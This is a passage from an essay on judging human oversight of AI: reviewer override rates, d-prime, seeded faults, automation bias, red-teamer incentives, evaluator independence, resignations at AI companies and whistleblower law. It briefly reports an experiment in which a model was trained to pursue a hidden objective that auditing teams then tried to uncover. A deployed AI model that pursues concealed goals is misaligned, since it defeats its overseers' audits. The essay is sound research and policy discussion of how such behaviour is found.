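A second layer of review may also achieve nothing. The US Board of Veterans' Appeals randomly selected 5–10% of its draft opinions for quality review. A 2019 study by Ames, Handan-Nader, Ho and Marcus, cited by Agarwal and colleagues, found that this review had no appreciable effect on how often cases came back after a further appeal. Because the selection was random, differences in case difficulty are unlikely to explain the result.

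Laux's principles help to decide who should check whom and who should hear about the result. They leave open what the checker should measure.

### Why override rates and review times mislead

A manager can easily count how often reviewers override the machine, but that rate alone doesn't show how well they review. If they almost never override it, they may be approving everything without looking, or the machine may be very good. A reviewer with a normal override rate may still be hardly any use.

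In a hypothetical example, two reviewers each see 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are faulty.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty outputs overridden (of 50) | 40 | 10 |
| Sound outputs overridden (of 950) | 60 | 90 |
| Total overridden | 100 | 100 |
| Override rate | 10% | 10% |

Reviewer A catches four times as many faults as reviewer B, but their override rates are identical. Someone who overrode every tenth output without reading it would catch five faults on average, only slightly fewer than reviewer B. If a regulator required an override rate of at least 10%, both reviewers and the person who read nothing would pass.

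A reviewer's override rate also changes when the AI changes. If an update cut the number of faults from 50 to 10 and reviewer A worked as before, A's override rate would fall to about 7%. A manager might wrongly conclude that A had become lazy.

Review times have similar problems. An expert may see at once what a novice takes ten minutes to find, and a file can stay open while the reviewer is away. Times may also reflect the employer's targets more than the reviewer's care. Gebrekidan reports a target of 172 videos an hour at TikTok, or about 21 seconds each, and moderators mostly watched at double speed. Very short times are still useful evidence, since nobody can read a 40-page file in ten seconds.

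### Separating skill from readiness to object

Signal detection theory gives a better measure. It assumes that each output arouses some degree of suspicion in the reviewer. Faulty outputs arouse more suspicion on average, but some sound outputs arouse more than some faulty ones, so the reviewer has to choose a level of suspicion at which to object.

Two rates describe the result. The hit rate is the share of faulty outputs that the reviewer overrides, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that the reviewer overrides. From these one can calculate skill, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime":

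$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

Here $z$ converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations, so that 50% becomes 0 and 80% becomes 0.84. Reviewer A has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 6.3%, which gives 0.84 + 1.53, or about 2.4. Reviewer B has rates of 20% and 9.5%, which gives −0.84 + 1.31, or about 0.5, compared with zero for a reviewer who guessed.

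A hypothetical reviewer C, who is as skilled as A but objects on weaker suspicion, would catch 45 of the 50 faults and wrongly override about 131 sound outputs. C's override rate would be nearly 18%, but d′ would still be 2.4. Because C catches five more faults than A but raises 71 more false alarms, C's approach is better only if missing a fault is at least 14 times as harmful as a false alarm. A missed fault may well be that harmful in a cancer scan but not in a spam filter. The organisation should decide openly how to weigh the two errors instead of leaving each reviewer to guess from the bonus scheme.

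Under the theory's assumptions, a reviewer can't raise d′ just by objecting more or less often, which makes it harder to game than an override rate. The calculation assumes that a reviewer's suspicion follows a normal curve with the same spread for faulty and sound outputs. It also gives no finite value when a reviewer has no false alarms or no misses, which happens often in small samples. Most importantly, calculating d′ requires someone to know which outputs are faulty.

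### Seeded faults

A seeded fault is a known error that the organisation plants in a reviewer's workload. For example, a benefits office could create a fictional claim in which the AI system appears to have misread a payslip and recommends a refusal. If the reviewer approves the refusal, the office records a miss and deletes the claim. It should also plant some fictional claims with correct recommendations, because otherwise it learns the hit rate but not the false-alarm rate.

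The office knows the answer before anyone reviews the claim, so the reviewer gains nothing by predicting an auditor's opinion. This is a big advantage over Facebook's score, provided that the planted errors have clear answers, as good gold questions do.

Airport security has long used this technique. Software adds an image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag, records whether the screener notices, and then reveals that the image was a test. Real bombs are so rare that an airport could learn almost nothing about its screeners by waiting for them.

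People also miss more targets when targets are rare. In a 2005 laboratory experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searched for targets in cluttered images. They missed 7% of them when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. People who rarely find anything apparently become quicker to say that nothing is there.

Seeding therefore changes the behaviour it measures. Suppose an AI system makes one error in 1,000 outputs and the organisation plants 20 more. Reviewers will find errors fairly often and will probably stay more alert, which helps while the seeding continues. But their score will overstate how well they would do without it. They will also learn that nearly every error they see is a test, and may treat a real one less seriously.

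Small samples are another limit. About 19 times in 20, a reviewer who catches 80% of faults in the long run will score between 65% and 95% on a set of 20 seeded faults. A month's results can identify someone who misses nearly everything, but they are too imprecise to decide a bonus.

The hardest problem is making the planted errors realistic. Test writers plant errors they can think of, while the AI system may fail in ways nobody expected. Reusing real past errors helps, but somebody noticed those, so they are probably easier to spot than average. Reviewers may also learn to recognise tests by a repeated name or a missing attachment, and warn one another.

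The organisation can check for this by slowly rechecking a random sample of the real outputs that the reviewer approved. In the earlier example, reviewers A and B each approved 900 outputs, and A missed ten faults while B missed 40. A sample of 90 from each reviewer would contain about one of A's misses and four of B's. If a reviewer catches nearly all the seeded faults but the organisation keeps finding obvious errors when it rechecks real outputs, the tests are too easy or the reviewer can recognise them as tests. Rechecking 90 files to find one miss takes a lot of time, so most organisations would have to combine results over several months.

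### Measuring automation bias

Even a reliable hit rate doesn't show why a reviewer missed a fault. The reviewer may have trusted the machine too much, or might have made the same mistake without it. To tell these explanations apart, an organisation can give reviewers the same files and randomly decide who sees the machine's recommendation.

The results can be awkward, as another invented example shows. Reviewers working alone get 15% of files wrong. When they see the machine's recommendation first, they get 40% wrong if it is wrong, which is strong automation bias, and only 5% wrong if it is correct. If the machine is wrong on 5% of files, its reviewers are wrong on about 6.8% overall. That is much better than reviewers working alone, but slightly worse than the machine without them, because they add more errors than they fix. They may still be worth having if the errors they fix are much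 more serious than the ones they add.

Warning reviewers about automation bias could also make them object too often. Experiments have found the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, in which people prefer a human's prediction even after learning that an algorithm is more accurate. A training course might turn reviewer A into reviewer C, who catches more faults only by objecting to more of everything. An organisation that tracked only hits would call the course a success, even if d′ hadn't changed and the reviewers were no better at telling good outputs from bad ones.

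Researchers have not agreed on a standard test. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, reports on a 2025 seminar of specialists in computing, psychology, philosophy and law. The participants discussed measuring whether overseers detect and override erroneous outputs, whether they follow the agreed procedure, and how well the whole arrangement performs over the long term. They also suggested comparing different designs, such as alternative screens, and repeating the evaluation as conditions change. Measuring how often overseers override erroneous outputs also requires counting how often they override correct ones, as reviewer C illustrates.

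According to Langer and colleagues, effective overseers need suitable intentions as well as knowledge and the power to intervene. Ordinary seeded faults are a poor test of intentions, because a reviewer risks nothing by reporting one and may even be praised for it. A reviewer who wants to please an employer could report every planted fault and still let through a real one that would stop a profitable product. An organisation could plant some faults that appear expensive to fix and see whether reviewers still report them. It would have to hide which faults were planted from the managers who would bear the apparent cost, because their reaction would otherwise reveal the test.

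## Red-teamers and safety evaluators: protecting unwelcome findings

A red-teamer's whole job is to find expensive faults, which a reviewer finds only occasionally. Safety evaluators do closely related work, measuring what a model can do and whether its safeguards hold, and some write the safety reports that accompany a release. Both groups' best work often costs the employer money, so it is hard to define good performance. An employer that pays them for finding problems will get many small ones, but if it prefers clean reports, it may stop hearing about the large ones.

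### Who hires them, and what the hirer controls

*Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (Suh, 2025) describes a workforce of company staff, specialists in fields such as medicine and finance, contractors from outsourcing firms, gig workers and unpaid volunteers. Developers also give early access to outside institutes, and some pay bounties to people who report faults. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) surveys past exercises, which differed in task (writing prompts or judging outputs), participants (experts or crowdworkers) and size (from under 100 people to 1,000 or more).

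Arrangements differ between companies, but these are typical:

| Who | Access and time | Pay and renewal | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Employer decides | Salary, often with shares | Needs employer's approval |
| Contractors and gig workers | Client decides | Depends on the client's next project | Usually none |
| Outside institutes | Developer decides | Own funders, or a fee from the developer | Negotiated |
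| Bounty hunters | Same as the public, or by invitation | A price for each accepted finding | Set by the programme's rules |
| Academics and volunteers | An ordinary account, which the developer can close | None from the developer | Free, but with some legal risk |

Even with the institutes, which look the most independent, the developer chooses which version of a model they see and for how long. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, disclosed in its August 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. Those staff may not have changed the conclusions at all, but an evaluator who expects a review may soften a sentence beforehand, and readers can't tell whether that happened.

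Contractors have the least protection. According to *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025), a paper on red-teamers' mental health, insecure contracts, limited healthcare benefits and a lack of open discussion make it hard to keep red-teaming safe for the people who do it. The paper suggests that non-disclosure agreements may partly explain the lack of discussion.

Some staff are not much better off. *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study, found that red-teamers were often marginal in their companies and that nobody acknowledged the psychological toll of the material. Men who said they were uncomfortable either left the team or moved to other work. One interviewee said that women had gradually taken over all the testing for pornographic content at their company, partly because a manager thought the work could harm men's health. A woman on that team could reasonably conclude that complaining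 works only for some people. If she says nothing and searches less thoroughly, the company's records will still show that somebody tested for pornography.

### Paying for each finding

The number of findings is the easiest measure to collect, and software companies have long paid for findings through bug bounties. Most programmes pay only the first person to report each bug. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues studied how this affects where people search in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2017). The chance of finding another bug in the same programme fell so quickly that higher rewards could hardly make up for it, so bug hunters had a strong incentive to switch to newly launched programmes where easy bugs remained.

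Suppose a company pays $200 per finding, and a red-teamer needs two hours to find a minor fault and 60 hours to find a serious, unusual one. The red-teamer then earns $100 an hour for finding minor faults and $3.33 an hour for finding serious ones. The company would have to pay $6,000 for the serious fault to make the two searches equally attractive, and more to compensate for the risk of finding nothing.

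Repeated findings make the problem worse. A red-teamer who has found one fault can often produce ten variations of it in an afternoon, and a developer that pays for each variation pays ten times for one repair. The developer could pay for each underlying cause instead, but then someone has to decide whether two reports have the same cause, and if the developer decides, it saves money by saying they do.

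Bounties can also attract reports of faults that don't exist. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended their bounty in January 2026 after a flood of poor reports, many written with AI. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, said the share of reports the maintainers could confirm had fallen from over 15% to under 5%. Chatbots probably caused most of that fall, because curl had paid bounties since 2019 without such trouble. But the prospect of money gave people a reason to send whatever a chatbot produced, and volunteers had to read it.

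A software bug usually stays fixed, but retraining an AI model to remove one fault may bring back another, so evaluators may never run out of easy findings. That would make payment per finding even less informative about whether the product is getting safer.

### Severity, coverage, novelty and what others find later

Paying by severity corrects the worst of this, provided that the product team doesn't grade the findings. The team has to fix whatever it calls severe and may have to postpone a release, which gives it a reason to grade low. An independent grader who doesn't know the release date would be better, but can assess a harm only after somebody has imagined how it might happen.

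A company can also measure coverage, the share of listed hazards that someone has tested. This encourages red-teamers to test dull subjects as well as easy ones. But a hazard can count as tested after one half-hearted attempt, and hazards that nobody listed don't lower the score. Coverage also depends on resources. Interviewees in *Organization Matters* described unequal access to computing power, and said that companies trying to catch up regarded security simply as avoiding mistakes and keeping users coming. A low score at such a company may reflect its budget.

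Rewarding novelty discourages repeats, but it also discourages people from checking whether an old fault has returned after an update. Companies badly need this dull work, so they should probably pay for it by the hour. Automation could do some of it and spare people from harmful material. Suh warns, however, that relying too much on automation can reduce red-teamers' agency, on which the value of their expertise depends.

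The most convincing measure of a red team's work is what others find later. If outsiders discover a serious fault a week after release, either the red team missed it or the team reported it and nobody acted. Only a dated record of the team's reports can show which happened. Later discoveries also depend on how many people are looking, so a popular chatbot's red team will look worse than an equally good team working on an obscure one.

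A company doesn't have to wait for the public. It can have two teams search separately and see how much their findings overlap, a method biologists use to estimate animal populations. If team A finds 30 faults, team B finds 20 and 10 are the same, B found a third of A's faults. If B also found a third of all faults, there are

$$\frac{30 \times 20}{10} = 60$$

in total. The teams have found 40 between them, so about 20 remain.

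This works only if every fault is equally easy to find. If some are harder, the formula can underestimate the total and make the system look safer than it is. Suppose there are 30 easy faults and 70 hard ones, and each team finds 80% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Each team then finds 31 faults, about 20 of which the other team also finds, and the formula estimates a total of 48. The teams have found 42 different faults between them, so the company would think six remained when there were really 58. An underestimate like this would be less likely if the teams had different backgrounds and their pay didn't encourage both to look for the easy faults.

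### What a clean report is worth

A report of no faults may mean that the model is safe, that the search was poor or that the evaluator kept quiet. Even an honest evaluator can miss a rare fault. If a fault appears in one attempt in 1,000, an evaluator who makes 300 independent attempts will miss it about 74% of the time, and would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Evaluators who report no faults should therefore state how many attempts they made, what they tried to find and what they ran out of time to test.

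The incentive to keep quiet can be much larger than any bounty. Suppose an evaluation firm thinks it has an 85% chance of winning the next contract, worth $300,000, if its report is clean, and a 65% chance if the report delays the product. The finding then costs the firm $60,000 on average, which a bonus of a few thousand dollars for each severe fault would not offset. A single non-renewable contract would remove the incentive, just as non-renewable terms freed judges in Strasbourg from having to seek reappointment. Anonymous reporting would help less in a small team, just as anonymous opinions did little for the WTO's three-member panels.

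An employer that rewards neither findings nor clean reports still has to know whether its evaluators are any good. It can test them by planting a fault in a model, much as it might plant one in a reviewer's queue. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them the objective. Three teams found it. The fourth did not, but it could only use the model, not examine its internal workings or training data.

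One model and four teams are too few to establish how much access matters, but the result is a reason not to score evaluators without recording what they could see. Otherwise a developer could restrict an evaluator's access and treat the resulting clean report as good news.

### Real dissenters and people assigned to disagree

A red-teamer who finds something serious still has to persuade colleagues who want to release the product. Those colleagues may discount the criticism because they know that criticizing is the red-teamer's job. Psychologists have tested something similar by comparing people who really disagree with a group to devil's advocates, who argue the other side because someone asked them to.

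Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared a real dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate. Participants knew that the first advocate privately believed the position being defended, knew that the second did not, and did not know what the third believed. Judged by the quantity and quality of the solutions participants produced, the real dissenter was more useful than all three devil's advocates.

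The first kind was sincere and still had less effect, so it apparently matters whether people think someone is speaking up by choice or on assignment. An earlier experiment had suggested a reason. People who heard a devil's advocate mostly thought of more support for their original view, while those who heard a real dissenter thought more widely.

Spirituality & Health (2018) describes one such experiment. Participants considered how much compensation someone should receive, and learned that two others agreed with them that it should be low. A third person either agreed as well or argued for high compensation, sincerely or as a devil's advocate. The researchers had written all the arguments in advance, and both kinds of dissenter used identical ones. Participants then listed their thoughts, which the researchers classified as the participants' own or as paraphrases of what they had read.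 Any difference between the two groups with a dissenter therefore can't be due to better arguments from the sincere one.

That control makes the experiment convincing, but it also limits how far the results apply to red teams, because a red-teamer can demonstrate a failure as well as argue about it. If a model gives dangerous advice in front of the product manager, it hardly matters whether the person at the keyboard is sincere. The experiment is more relevant to the discussion after the demonstration, about how often the failure will happen and whether it justifies a delay. It also measured how well people thought rather than whether they reached the right decision, and the dissenters weren't risking their jobs.

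In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth argues that even a mistaken dissenter frees others to speak, because a majority's power depends on unanimity. A company could therefore ask each team member separately, before the meeting, whether they would release the model, and have someone who said no present the case against release, instead of just appointing someone to attack the plan. This works only if people can say no without damaging their careers, and recent events at the leading AI companies give them some reason to doubt that they can.

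### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, and those who signed could not reveal that the agreement existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign, although he expected to lose about 85% of his family's net worth.

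After the report, OpenAI said that it had never taken back anyone's vested shares and would not. It removed the non-disparagement terms from its standard exit papers and released former employees from them, except where the promise was mutual. The threat could have discouraged criticism even if OpenAI never carried it out, just as a pay cut that Spain never applied may have kept some judges working harder.

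These terms were especially harmful because they covered opinions. A confidentiality agreement stops a former evaluator from publishing test results, but a promise not to disparage also stops the evaluator from saying the tests were too short.

Withdrawing them did not settle what current staff could publish. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on research about the risks of highly capable AI, and that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had increasing influence over what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine. Miles Brundage, a senior policy researcher who left later that year, cited publishing constraints as one of his reasons for leaving, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*.

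### The resignations of 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September 2026 with a post accusing both Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". He had trained models, not tested them. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) quotes his view that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but felt locked in a race.

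Coxon's motives are easier to trust than most. He told Axios that he had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his shares vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising its valuation, though he still holds shares in OpenAI. But Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, also reports that Coxon had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. He was worried about the future: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." His resignation is therefore evidence of how an informed insider judged the risks, not of Anthropic having suppressed a finding.

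Neither company immediately replied to the Associated Press, whose report appears in Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Anthropic had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Two senior people still at Anthropic said more. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who worked on the planted-objective experiment, wrote in a personal capacity that commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors kept companies building.

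Two senior researchers said this in public and kept their jobs, at least at the time, which counts in Anthropic's favour. It is weaker evidence of how the company would treat a junior evaluator, or a contractor who wants to object to a particular product a week before its release. The researchers' warnings concerned the whole industry, and Anthropic's leaders have made similar ones.

David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI, reported on 3 October, relates more closely to evaluators' daily work. He said he had led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's major launches, and Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) describes him as the former head of transparency work on its safety team. In an essay for The Atlantic, he called the company's culture "broken". He objected mainly to "iterative deployment", which The Express Tribune's *OpenAI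 safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) describes as releasing a system and strengthening the safeguards when problems emerge. He thought this guaranteed periodic failures, and that the failures were growing with the systems' abilities.

His reason for not staying to argue is more useful here than his criticism of the strategy. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), Robinson wrote that he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting" that they seldom had a chance to consider big changes. The schedule left no time for dissent, so nobody had to forbid it. Dutch judges had made a similar complaint in their manifesto, although they could publish it and remain judges.

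OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, and that it was expanding its work with outside evaluators. OpenAI had scrapped a model called Astra 6.1 by the end of September, which partly supports this reply. But that decision doesn't show whether an evaluator further down the company can safely ask for a delay.

Two days before the news about Robinson, OpenAI said it had parted ways with three researchers who had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). They had allegedly given the information to an outside AI safety group (Washenko, *OpenAI fires three employees who allegedly shared info*, 2026). Bot Mutiny notes that there was no reported connection with Robinson's departure.

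OpenAI may have been right to dismiss them. A developer has to keep some things secret, including details that would help someone misuse a model, and the public does not know what the three shared. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, an evaluator who knows only that people lost their jobs after contact with a safety group may avoid even permitted contact, unless the company explains clearly what was allowed.

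### Should safety-minded staff leave?

In *‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’*, an open letter published on 8 October 2026, deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio argues that the companies' safety work isn't slowing a dangerous race enough and sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He warns from experience about motivated reasoning, since he had long told himself that the risks were remote so that he could continue with work he loved. He also quotes Coxon's description of colleagues who accept that the race will happen and concentrate on making their own part of it safe.

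Bengio concedes that people inside a company have far more information and resources to do good with. He also has a stake in whether they leave, because he founded LawZero, a non-profit that builds AI and wants to recruit some of them. That doesn't refute him, but the letter offers no evidence that departures have made a company more careful.

The best argument for staying is that if the people most willing to object all leave, the safety team will agree with management more often, and its reports will look more reassuring although the models are no safer. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, describes former colleagues who feared that less conscientious people would replace them if they stopped. This argument is convenient for anyone with a large salary and unvested shares, as Bengio would point out. It is still strong for an evaluator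 whose objections have delayed or changed a release, but someone who can't name such a case after several years has much less reason to stay.

Benton chose a third course and planned to join METR. He argues that the political will to restrain AI companies won't exist while outsiders can't see their most advanced work, so independent assessors have to show that outside checks are possible. An assessor at METR doesn't depend on an AI company for promotion, but still needs the companies' cooperation to see their models. Benton therefore also wants stricter reporting of incidents and near-misses, and independent assessment of whether companies meet minimum safety standards.

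### What the law protects

Most people would rather report a problem without resigning. In June 2024 a group of current and former AI company employees, including Kokotajlo, published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. Newer laws and proposals only partly address this.

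| Measure | Status | Does it cover contractors? | Does it cover lawful but unwelcome opinions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No | Only about a specific and substantial catastrophic danger |
| EU whistleblower rules | Applied to the AI Act since August 2026 | Yes | No, the report must concern a breach |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Bill introduced in May 2025 | Yes | Only about a substantial and specific danger |
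| Safe harbour for outside researchers | Proposal for voluntary commitments | Not for work done under contract | Yes, if the research is in good faith |

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents at companies that develop the largest models. They may report a danger even if no one has broken the law, but the danger must be catastrophic, which roughly means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give whoever uses it monthly updates on the company's response. An early version of the bill covered contractors, but the final law does not. The law protects only reports made to the authorities or to certain people inside the company, so it does not protect someone who goes to the press, as Coxon and Robinson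 in effect did.

The European Union's rules cover more people. The AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's requirements for general-purpose models, opened a confidential reporting channel in November 2025. Since August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the Act. It covers former staff, the self-employed, volunteers and people who work for contractors and suppliers, which includes outsourced red-teamers. But people who report need reasonable grounds to think they are reporting a breach of the law. A contractor outside Europe may also find it hard to enforce a European right against a local employer.

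In the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bipartisan AI Whistleblower Protection Act. As introduced, the bill would protect employees and independent contractors who report security vulnerabilities, violations of federal law or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger. Employment agreements could not waive that protection. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

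Outside researchers have a different problem, since a developer can close their accounts or sue them. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed two voluntary commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a developer would promise not to sue people who do good-faith research in the public interest and follow established rules for disclosing vulnerabilities. Under a technical one, it would promise not to close their accounts for that research. The most important condition is that the company must not have sole discretion over what counts as good faith, because it could then withdraw the protection from anyone who found something embarrassing. Meta and Anthropic had that discretion at the time.

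*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre and colleagues, also proposed standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes that accept more kinds of flaw, and a way to send each report to every developer whose system might share the flaw. This would also help with novelty and repeats, because a central record would show who reported a flaw first. It would do little for a red-teamer under contract, who has promised to report only to the client.

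None of these measures would protect a contract evaluator in California who thinks a chatbot makes lonely users dependent on it, if the chatbot breaks no law and nobody expects it to cause a catastrophe. A company could protect that person with a contract that lets evaluators put objections in the release file in their own words, requires whoever approves the release to answer in writing, and lets evaluators publish their conclusions after a fixed period, without details that would help an attacker. The contract would also have to bind any outside firm that employs the evaluators. Few gig workers could afford to sue over a broken promise, so the file should also go to somebody outside the company who can ask why an objection has no answer.
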